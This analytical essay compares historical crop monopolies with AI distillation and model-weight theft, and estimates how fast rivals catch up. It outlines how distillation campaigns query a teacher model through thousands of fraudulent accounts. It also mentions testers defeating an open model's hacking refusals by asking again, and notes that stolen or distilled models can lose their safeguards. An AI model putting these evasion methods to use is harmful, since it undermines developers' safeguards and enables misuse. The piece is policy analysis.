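Cutting off foreign customers is an expensive way to keep a model from foreign rivals, so most developers would rather keep selling its answers and guard only the weights. That works as long as buyers cannot rebuild the model from those answers. Plant monopolies had the same problem when they sold seeds, because buyers might be able to grow them.

### Nutmegs and coffee beans

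Nutmegs, unlike cloves, are seeds, but buyers could not have grown the ones the Dutch sold, because the Dutch dried them over a slow fire for weeks and drying kills the seed. The Dutch also soaked them in lime, probably to keep insects out. Chest of Books' *Source, Etc*, a chapter from an old pharmacy textbook, follows an authority of 1898 in concluding that this was very probably the reason, and descriptions from the 1770s already explain the lime as protection against worms. Many popular accounts, among them Deccan Herald's *When the world went nuts over nutmeg*, say instead that the lime was meant to stop buyers from growing the nutmegs, and some officials may have believed that it had that effect.

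Preparing the spice for market therefore protected the monopoly by accident, but not against anyone who came to Maluku for living plants, as the French did in 1770.

Coffee has a similar story with even less evidence for it. Coffee Review treats as legend the claim that Arab exporters parched or boiled every bean before it left their country. By tradition, an Indian pilgrim named Baba Budan smuggled out seven seeds in about 1650 by binding them to his belly, and planted them near his cave in southern India. Whether or not either story is true, treating exported beans could not have stopped a visitor from taking fresh ones.

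### Hybrid maize

Twentieth-century maize breeders sold living seed that was hardly worth copying. A breeder fertilises maize plants with their own pollen for several generations, until each line breeds true. These inbred lines are stunted and yield poorly, but crossing two unrelated ones produces a uniform hybrid that yields far more than either parent. In Iowa, hybrids went from under 10 per cent of the maize area in 1935 to over 90 per cent in 1939.

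Seed saved from a hybrid crop disappoints because of how genes pass to the next generation. Wherever the two parent lines carry different versions of a gene, every hybrid plant has one copy of each. When the hybrids pollinate one another, only half of their offspring inherit both versions, and the others get two copies of the same one. About half of the hybrid's advantage disappears. If the hybrid yields *H* and the parent lines yield *P* on average, the next generation yields roughly

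*H* − (*H* − *P*) / 2

If a hybrid yields 12 tonnes a hectare and its parents yield 4, seed saved from it yields about 8. At $170 a tonne, a farmer who plants saved seed loses $680 a hectare, roughly twice what American farmers pay for new seed. Farmers therefore buy new seed every year without being legally required to, while the company grows the parent lines in its own fields and keeps them secret.

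The protection is weaker against a skilled breeder, who can self-pollinate the offspring of a rival's hybrid for several years and select good new lines from them. Bags of hybrid seed also tend to contain a few kernels of a parent line. To make a hybrid, seed companies plant both parent lines in the same field and remove the tassels, which carry the pollen, from one line. If workers miss a tassel, that plant can fertilise itself, and its kernels go into the bag. So seed companies also rely on contracts that forbid buyers to breed from the seed, and on the courts. In 1994 an American appeals court upheld an award of $46.7 million to Pioneer against Holden, a competitor that had developed a parent line from Pioneer's.

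### Mo Hailong and the parent lines

In May 2011 a DuPont Pioneer field manager found two men, one of them on his knees in the soil, at an Iowa field where the company was growing parent seed. One of the men was Mo Hailong, a Chinese citizen who lived in Florida and worked for Dabeinong, a Beijing agricultural company with a maize seed business.

FBI agents followed Mo's group for more than two years. Its members took parent seed from the fields of Pioneer and Monsanto, bought hybrid seed from dealers, and used two farms they had acquired in Iowa and Illinois. In September 2012 customs officers at Chicago's main airport found envelopes of seed inside microwave popcorn boxes in the luggage of two of Mo's associates. Prosecutors charged Mo and five others in December 2013 with conspiring to steal trade secrets, but the others were out of reach in China or elsewhere. Mo pleaded guilty in January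 2016. That October a judge sentenced him to three years in prison and ordered him to give up the farms.

The Justice Department put the loss of a single parent line at five to eight years of research and at least $30 million. Dabeinong could have bought as much hybrid seed as it liked, yet its employees took considerable risks to obtain the parent lines. This is good evidence that hybrid seed reveals little about its parents.

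### How distillation works

A customer who pays for access to an AI model gets its answers but not its weights, which stay on the developer's machines, much as a buyer can get a harvest without the plant. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of those answers to train competing models, as seed companies forbid breeding from their seeds.

Distillation is a way of learning from the harvest. Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the one in training the student. The process usually goes like this:

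1. The developer of the student writes or collects thousands of questions that call for the skill it wants, such as fixing faulty code.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, ideally with the steps that led to each one.
3. It checks the answers and throws out the bad ones.
4. It trains the student on what is left, adjusting the weights so that the student becomes more likely to give the teacher's answer to each question.
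5. It tests the student and collects more examples wherever the student is still weak.

In the fourth step, the student predicts each answer one token at a time, and training lowers a penalty for every token it thought unlikely:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the student gave to the teacher's token at position *i*. A probability of 0.25 adds 1.39 to the sum, while a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. Over many examples, the student learns the teacher's way of working through a problem and can then apply it to questions nobody asked the teacher.

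The teacher can also score several answers that the student writes, and the developer uses the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student can then find answers that the teacher never wrote.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a Chinese example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model that Alibaba had published. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to teams short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query. The American company's chips have to produce that answer only once.

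### The evidence on scale

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer. DeepSeek had collected reasoning and used Claude to grade answers. It had also asked for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. Moonshot and MiniMax had concentrated on coding and on tasks in which a model uses other software. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

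A larger accusation followed in June. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges a day per account, no more than a busy programmer might have, which helps explain why the company found the accounts hard to detect. Distillers also disguise their identities and locations, and resellers who serve ordinary Chinese users sell records of those users' chats to model makers.

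These numbers are small compared with the amount of text that a large model learns from. The table compares the total number of tokens in the answers, based on a guess of 2,000 per answer on average, with the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek reported pre-training its V3 model.

| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens, at 2,000 each | Share of V3's pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
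| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 7 billion | 0.05% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.2% |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 58 billion | 0.4% |

These companies' models could not have gotten most of their knowledge from Claude. But post-training uses far less text than pretraining, and a few thousand well-chosen examples can change how a model reasons. By that standard, MiniMax and Alibaba had collected a great deal. Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek is so low that, if distillation mattered much to DeepSeek, it must have relied mainly on other models.

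Anthropic based its attributions on technical traces such as network addresses and account details, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. It competes with the companies it accused and was arguing for chip controls on China at the time, so it had reasons to present the campaigns as important. It could count exchanges on its own service more reliably than it could judge what the Chinese companies gained from them.

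### The American advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had together taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

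Some of the dates in the agencies' account conflict. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and the first version of R1 had appeared in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or been careless with the dates.

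The timing also raises a question about their claim that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for only three days in June 2026 before the licence order. It came back on 1 July, and Moonshot published K3's weights the same month. Any data from Fable 5 could have gone only into the final weeks of K3's training. It might still have improved K3's coding, but it cannot account for most of K3's ability.

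China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, accused Washington of double standards, and promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry also dismissed the advisory. The commerce ministry had already argued in July that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

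The ministry is right that distillation is common, and it is not illegal in itself. The ministry's comparison with American companies is weaker, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models for others to build on, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access on terms that forbid distillation. The ministry's answer also did not address the fraudulent accounts. Chinese officials were a little more accommodating in private. According to AsiaOne, they told American officials at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

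American developers are also awkward plaintiffs, because they trained their own models on internet text whose authors mostly never agreed to it. Using false accounts to break a contract is a different wrong, but the developers and those authors have much the same complaint, that somebody learned from their work without paying.

### How much capability distillation transfers

American officials and people close to the Chinese companies disagree about how much difference distillation has made. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed in on American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a position between the two, attributing the progress "in significant part" to what the companies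 extracted.

Nobody outside the companies can currently settle this. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the skill being copied, the student model and the developer's ability to use the data. To measure it properly, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the teacher model's answers and once without, and publish both results. Chinese companies have no reason to do this for models they present as their own achievement.

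Some indirect evidence goes against the American official's claim. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 came out late because the company had tried and failed to train it on Huawei chips before going back to Nvidia's. A Chinese blogger also blamed shortages of computing power and cash for V4 handling only text. A company that could get most of what it needed from another model's answers should not have had so much trouble over chips. Moonshot's unusual design for K3 also could not have come from Claude's answers, because a model's answers do not reveal how its layers work.

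But distillation can matter a great deal without being the main cause. A company with a good base model still has to teach it to work through long tasks, and good examples of such work are slow and expensive to find. At $25 per million tokens, 13 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $650,000, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run. Paying people to write that many worked solutions would cost far more. Distillation probably saves a strong follower months of work on particular skills but does little for a company without a strong model of its own. Similarly, a rival maize breeder can use a competitor's hybrid as breeding material, while a farmer lacks the means to do so.

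The maize comparison also understates the risk. Genetics fixes the loss in saved seed at about half of the hybrid's advantage, however hard the farmer works. The developer of a student model can reduce its shortfall by collecting more examples and adding other training, so the student may come close to the teacher on the skills the developer cares about most.

### What distillation cannot transfer

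A model's answers do not contain its weights. A student model trained on those answers learns only what its developer thought to ask about, and the teacher may have abilities that none of the questions called on. The answers also reveal little about the teacher's training methods, failed experiments or data. A company that relied on answers alone would know how the last good model behaved but would be no better at building the next one. The Shanghai researchers who worked with o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

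Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a related argument in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He thought the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting and blocking distillation. That would be true of a company that depended on a steady supply of answers. But the skills a distilled model has already learned stay in its weights even if that supply ends, and its developer can use it to produce training examples for the next model.

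Customers also cannot distil a model that nobody sells, so distillation gives no access to the unreleased models that may be the most valuable to steal.

The student does not automatically acquire the teacher's safeguards either. Anthropic considers illicitly distilled models unlikely to keep the protections that stop Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. The student's developer can add its own safeguards, but a military user might not want any. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that researchers had trained defence systems on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A student with a few of the teacher's skills may be enough for a narrow military task.

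### Can developers spoil the harvest?

The American agencies advised developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that a student model learns less from them. Anthropic is working on a similar method that would leave ordinary customers' answers as good as before. Popular accounts wrongly credit the Dutch with a similar trick, killing nutmegs so that buyers couldn't grow them. A dead nutmeg tastes the same to a cook, though, whereas a subtly worse answer may mislead whoever reads it.

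Finding the right accounts is difficult. Suppose a developer has 100 million accounts and distillers run 25,000 of them. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags one honest customer in a thousand would flag 22,500 distillers and about 100,000 honest customers, so more than four fifths of the altered answers would go to honest customers. Looking for groups of accounts that behave alike should work better than judging accounts one at a time, and Anthropic says it has built tools to do this, but distillers can respond by behaving more like other customers.

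Just Security argues that defences of this kind will not deter companies that lose nothing when a developer catches them. It proposes putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the American trade blacklist first, then adding financial sanctions in stages if they continue. It acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American industry needs. In June, according to Reuters, the Commerce Department planned to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Uren doubts that anything short of switching the models off for everyone would stop distillation, because too many people in China make money selling access to them.

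A developer can still choose what to sell. It can hold back its strongest model, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations, or show customers a model's answers and hide the reasoning. But answers are harder for customers to check without the reasoning, and a developer that sells a model to only a few organisations has to earn back hundreds of millions of dollars from them, while competitors can sell theirs to anyone.

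## How long rivals take to catch up

How much a developer gives up by holding back its strongest model depends on how soon a competitor can offer an equal one. So does the value of stealing the model, since a rival gains almost nothing from the theft if it would have built an equal next month, but a great deal if that would have taken ten years.

### Lags for the crops

In the table below, rivals have caught up when growers outside the monopoly holder's control first sell more than the original source, either worldwide or in a major market. For rubber, that was 1913, when plantation output passed that of the Amazon forest. A rule based on price would give 1912, so the choice of rule matters little for rubber.

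| Crop | Containment time | Successful taking | Competitive | Catch-up lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutmeg | 149 years, from 1621 | 1770 | No clear date | Several decades |
| Cloves | 114 years, from 1656 | 1770 | 1840s | About 75 years |
| Coffee | No clear start | 1699 | 1720s | About 25 years |
| Vanilla | No clear start | Around 1820 | By 1900 | Up to 80 years |
| Tea | No clear start | 1848 | Late 1880s | About 40 years |
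| Cinchona | At least 123 years, from 1737 | 1860 | Late 1880s | 25 to 30 years |
| Rubber | No clear start | 1876 | 1913 | 37 years |

Only the spices have a clear starting date for containment, because the Dutch East India Company seized them by force. The other plants grew in one region until somebody wanted them elsewhere. For cinchona, the count starts with La Condamine's failed attempt to take it out in 1737. The first batch of rubber seed to reach Kew came to nothing, but a successful transfer from Brazil followed within three years. Rubber's faster transfer had less to do with guards than with how hard people were trying.

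The lags are also approximate. Most Indian tea came from the native Assam plant, so Fortune's voyage is only a convenient starting point. Still, nobody who took a plant caught up in less than about twenty-five years, and the time the trees needed to grow explains only part of that. Rubber growers also needed a market and a way to tap the trees, and vanilla growers needed a way to pollinate the flowers by hand, which a boy worked out using a stick.

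### Coffee passes from hand to hand

Coffee had the shortest lag and spread furthest, partly because rulers gave the plants to one another. In the seventeenth century nearly all traded coffee came from the hills of Yemen through the port of Mocha. The Dutch East India Company, which was then guarding its own cloves, shipped coffee seedlings to Java from India's Malabar coast, where people already grew the plant. A flood destroyed the first shipment, in 1696, but the second, in 1699, took root. By the late 1720s most of the coffee sold in Amsterdam came from Java.

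The Company also sent a tree to Amsterdam's botanical garden. In 1714 the city's burgomaster gave Louis XIV of France a young plant, which went into the royal garden in Paris. About nine years later a naval officer, Gabriel de Clieu, carried a seedling from Paris to Martinique, and coffee spread from there through the French Caribbean. By the late 1780s Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, grew about half of the world's coffee.

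The Dutch had planted coffee in Suriname, and it spread to neighbouring French Guiana. In 1727 Francisco de Melo Palheta, a Portuguese officer from Brazil, went there to help settle a border dispute and came home with seeds. In the popular version, the governor refused to give him any, but the governor's wife hid some in a bouquet for him. By the 1840s Brazil was growing more coffee than any other country.

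Yemen's growers had no say in any of these transfers after the first. Once the Dutch and the French both had the coffee tree, a third country could approach whichever of them was less careful. The Dutch gave the plant to a competitor as a courtesy, although they knew from the spice trade what a rival could do with a tree. A government that stole a model could likewise share it with an ally, sell it or lose it. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked to the public through researchers Meta had approved.

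### Models that companies give away

The nearest thing in AI to the burgomaster's gift is an open-weight release. Woodward and Rogoyski write that American companies such as Meta began the practice and Chinese ones such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead it. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and favours open models. Mozilla also found that none of sixteen notable releases included the full recipe for the training data.

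Companies give model weights away to win users. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the benefits to those users, who can host a model privately, adapt it to particular tasks, and keep using it without the provider changing or withdrawing it. But developers who publish weights lose their means of stopping misuse. In the institute's tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

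A closed model is worth stealing only for what it can do beyond the best free model, so that gap matters more to a would-be thief than the total cost of training.

### Measuring the gap in months

The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results with a method that psychologists developed for school exams. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

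*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI's software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts abilities on a scale where each extra 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the leader, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about twelve and a half, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro gets right half the time. CAISI estimated the lag by finding the American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

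In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro had matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private software benchmark, which no developer could have trained for, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects CAISI of a political agenda and says independent measurements show a roughly constant gap between American and Chinese models, where CAISI shows a widening one. The suspicion is reasonable, since a government that wants to justify export controls may want to find that China is falling behind. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and its estimate of eight months is close to others. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a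 range from four to fourteen. CAISI's estimate of the size of the gap is therefore easier to trust than its finding that the gap is widening.

Another common measure, the difference in test scores, makes the gap look much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 per cent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in May 2023. But scores bunch together when a test becomes easy for every model. A lag in months is more useful for judging containment, because it measures how long having the better model is an advantage.

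### Open models against closed ones

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date when the best closed model was no better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. The lag averaged four months. It rises to six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one, so two of those six months depend on how one treats statistical noise.

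Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and because closed companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of seventeen benchmarks, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers probably train harder for tests they can see. The private figure is therefore more relevant to anyone buying a model for unfamiliar work.

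Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long each task would take a person. It estimated that open models lag the best closed models by 4.4 months, a gap at which the closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the closed model succeeds half the time on twelve-hour tasks, the open one does so on tasks of about seven hours.

The most recent measurement is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days between the release of the first closed model to reach a given score on a combined index and the day an open model with an equal score had its weights published. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November. By 3 December that lag had grown to 93 days, simply because 29 more days had passed. The best American open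 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the strongest open models now come mainly from China.

A follower's lag therefore has a sawtooth pattern, falling at each release and growing by a day every day until the next. The average lag is roughly the lag at release plus half the time between releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of that computing power. If Moonshot's lag at release were two months, a one-year interval would raise its average lag from five months to eight. Other Chinese developers might release models in between, though one of them, Z.ai,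 is itself late with a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. These accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans.

### Hacking ability

Skills that worry governments, such as hacking, may spread at a different speed from general ability. UK AISI's July analysis compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the long attacks. Open models had been 6 to 10 months behind for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that lag for the later GLM-5.3.

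*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for the earlier GLM-5.2.

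The two institutes did not give the lag in months, and K3's overall hacking score rests on a single benchmark. They also tested the American models with safeguards switched off. Customers don't get the models that way, but the comparison is right for a theft because a thief could switch the safeguards off too. K3 was better at hacking than every earlier open model but far worse than the two American models that had made a large jump in hacking ability that April. The time open models take to make the same jump will be a better measure of the hacking lag than the averages from before it.

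| Source | Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
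| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Most of these estimates measure open-weight models, which are a fair stand-in for Chinese models because the best open-weight models are Chinese. All of the estimates compare models that people can already use. Leading developers may have had equally good models in private for months before release, so the lag behind their internal models is probably longer.

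### The same ability for less computing

Followers can catch up without stealing anything because better methods make it cheaper to match earlier frontier models. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, if the trend up to 2023 has held. The leaders still spend more on each new model, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year.

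A simple calculation shows what this means for a poorer rival. Suppose the leader's training budget is *k* times the rival's, and the rival's budget doubles *g* times a month. The rival can afford the leader's present model after

*t* = log₂ *k* / (1/8 + *g*) months

If the rival's budget grows two and a half times a year, *g* is about 0.11. A rival with a quarter of the leader's budget then needs eight and a half months, one with a tenth needs fourteen, and one with a hundredth needs a little over two years. The formula assumes that the rival's methods are as good as the leader's and that both trends continue. It leaves out cheaper chips, which would shorten the times. The first result is close to CAISI's eight months partly by luck, since nobody outside the companies knows the real ratio of budgets.

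A given level of ability also gets cheaper to use. UK AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

No plant monopoly faced rivals who could catch up without obtaining the plant. A country without clove seed could never have grown clove trees. Matching a given AI model gets easier every year, so a country without the weights can catch up in a year or two if it can pay for the training, and sooner if it steals them.

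### What one theft would gain

Suppose a rival is eight months behind the leader, as CAISI estimated for China, and steals the leader's newest model on the day it comes out. The rival would need perhaps two months to put the model to use, a guess that allows for working without the developer's help.

Without the theft, the rival would have built an equal model in month eight. With it, the rival has one in month two, so it gains six months at most. The leader keeps working in the meantime, and the stolen model gets older:

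| Months since the theft | Lag without the theft | Lag with the stolen model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 8 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 6 | 8 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 8 | 8 months | 8 months | None |

By month eight the rival's own researchers have caught up with the stolen model, so the theft no longer helps. Averaged over the first year, the theft gains the rival a month and a half.

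Repeated theft keeps a rival's lag short. If a spy copies the newest model every three months, the lag stays between two and five months and averages three and a half, compared with the original eight. Copying it twice a year brings the average down to five. A developer that discovers the intruder after the first theft therefore loses much less than one that never notices. Java's planters, by contrast, needed Mamani's seed only once, because Bolivia did not produce a better cinchona tree the next year.

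How much time a theft saves also depends on who is stealing. A country with no developer of its own can already use the best open model, which on Raschka's measure was about three months behind the leaders in December. If it took two months to get a stolen model running, it would gain one month, and a team that needed three months or more would gain nothing. The gap is wider on private tests, so by that measure the theft would gain more. Any thief would gain most from a model the company has not yet released. If the leader finishes a model three months before selling it, a rival eight months behind the released models is eleven months behind that one. Stealing it on completion would gain the rival nine months, allowing two months to get it running.

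### When the gain lasts

So far the rival's researchers have worked at the same speed as before the theft. Suppose instead that the stolen model helps them, so that they work *r* times as fast. When the model starts running in month two, they are six months' work short of matching it. They now do that work in 6/*r* months. More generally, with an original lag of *L* months and *d* months to put the model to use, the rival finishes early by

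(*L* − *d*) × (1 − 1/*r*) months

This gain lasts because the rival has made the progress itself. If the stolen model makes research 25% faster, the lag falls from eight months to 6.8. If it doubles the speed, the lag falls to five months. In Banerjee's case, where research goes five times faster, a single theft would leave the rival 3.2 months behind.

The rival does not overtake the leader under this formula. To do so, it would have to keep working faster than the leader after matching the stolen model, even though the leader would have newer models to help its researchers. A rival might manage this if it had more chips or if the leader had paused to deal with a safety problem. A lead of a given length would also matter more than it does today, because if both sides' research ran twice as fast, a five-month lead would contain as much progress as a ten-month lead does now.

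The answer therefore depends mainly on *r*. If *r* is 1, one theft is a temporary setback for the developer, and the strongest reason to guard the weights is to prevent further thefts. If *r* is 2 or more, a single theft permanently removes a large part of the lead. Nobody has published a measurement of *r* for a rival in this position, but two things would limit it. The rival's own models already help its researchers, so *r* counts only the extra help from a model eight months better. The research also needs chips for experiments. Moonshot has the staff and the methods, but it still expects each major model to take twice as long if it loses its computing abroad. Smuggled chips would ease that limit for some developers.

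Research speed hardly matters to an attacker who needs only one working copy of a model. UK AISI treats the four to seven months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. A group that stole the weights on release day would cut that to the time it took to copy them and set them up.

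## Where the comparison fails

Rivals eventually took and profited from every crop in the table of catch-up lags, which is largely why people still tell the stories. Crops that stayed where their holders wanted them have no smuggler like Fortune or Wickham to write about. A comparison built on famous thefts will therefore make containment look weaker than it was.

Suppose holders tried to guard twenty crops and rivals took ten of them within a century. If later writers described nine of the thefts but only two of the crops that rivals did not take, a reader would find nine thefts in eleven cases and conclude that containment fails more than 80 per cent of the time, when it failed half the time.

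### The dye that stayed in Mexico

Cochineal is a red dye made from the dried bodies of an insect. Indigenous farmers in southern Mexico raised the insects on prickly pear cactus, and after the conquest Spain sold the dye to Europe's luxury cloth makers. Distillations' *Red the World Over* (2025) reports that only silver consistently earned the Crown more over three centuries of colonial rule. From 1674 Spain required warships to carry or escort every shipment.

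Spain kept most foreigners out of its American colonies, and its officials concentrated cochineal production in the province of Oaxaca, where they could watch for adulterated dye and foreign buyers. The secrecy worked well enough that European naturalists were still arguing in the early eighteenth century about whether cochineal was an animal or a plant. The viceroy appointed a judge to oversee the trade in 1572, and no foreigner is known to have taken the live insect until 205 years later. That is longer than the Dutch held nutmeg, and Spain did it without destroying anyone else's crop.

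The foreigner was Nicolas-Joseph Thiéry de Menonville, a French botanist who landed at Veracruz in 1777 with money from his government. Officials let him collect plants around the port but refused him a passport for the interior, and the viceroy ordered him to leave Mexico. He went to Oaxaca anyway, dressed as a Spaniard and ready to claim he was a Catalan doctor. He bought cactus pads covered with insects from Indigenous growers, telling one that they were for a gout ointment, and the growers willingly explained how to raise the insects. Customs officers looked into his boxes and let him pass.

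He got the insects to grow in the French colony of Saint-Domingue but died of a fever in 1780. His successors neglected them and lost them, and carried on with a wild kind that gave a poorer dye.

Achim's *Cochineal* describes how observers at the time explained the failure. José Antonio de Alzate, a Mexican scholar, thought only Indigenous growers had the necessary patience and skill. They built nests for the insects, sheltered them from the cold and cleaned them with brushes of squirrel and deer hair. The naturalist Alexander von Humboldt thought the work took too many hours to pay anywhere else. Both were partly right, since a single rainstorm could ruin a season's harvest. But Alzate also wanted to protect Oaxaca's trade, and later growers proved him wrong. Guatemala, which started with live insects from Oaxaca, was producing two million pounds a year by the 1850s, and the Canary Islands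 exported four million by the late 1860s. Thiéry de Menonville's early death probably did more harm to the French project than any lack of skill.

*From Cochineal to Coffee* (Gatto, 2020) shows that Spain itself ended the monopoly. In 1819 the Crown, bankrupt and losing its empire, allowed Guatemala and Yucatán to raise cochineal because it needed the revenue. Mexico became independent two years later, and the insect soon spread around the world. The price in Oaxaca fell from an unusually high 3.5 pesos a pound in 1820 to about 0.7 in 1858.

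Chemists then developed synthetic dyes that replaced cochineal. William Henry Perkin, an English student, produced a purple dye from coal tar in 1856, and by 1878 German chemists had a red almost identical to cochineal's. Oaxaca's output fell from about 495,000 pounds in 1883 to under 4,000 in 1889. The industries in Guatemala and the Canary Islands, which had taken Oaxaca's trade, collapsed as well.

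Cochineal weakens the view that containment fails, because France gained almost nothing even after a determined Frenchman stole the insect. It also supports the view that containment gains time, since Spain's policy lasted another forty-two years after the theft. But it should not reassure an AI developer much, because the chemists who ended the trade never needed a live insect, just as a company that trains an equally good model never needs the leader's weights. Chemists took centuries to develop a substitute, whereas AI companies now match a leading model in months.

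### Counting ordinary thefts

Histories of plant transfer also leave out quiet successes. Beinart and Middleton (2004), in *Plant Transfers in Historical Perspective*, point out that historians have concentrated on botanists and the institutions that employed them, and suggest that much of the movement may have come from countless everyday exchanges and accidents. The farmers who carried rubber seeds home from Malaya to Sumatra are an example. Famous cases therefore exaggerate how often thieves broke a guarded monopoly and understate how often plants spread without a famous thief.

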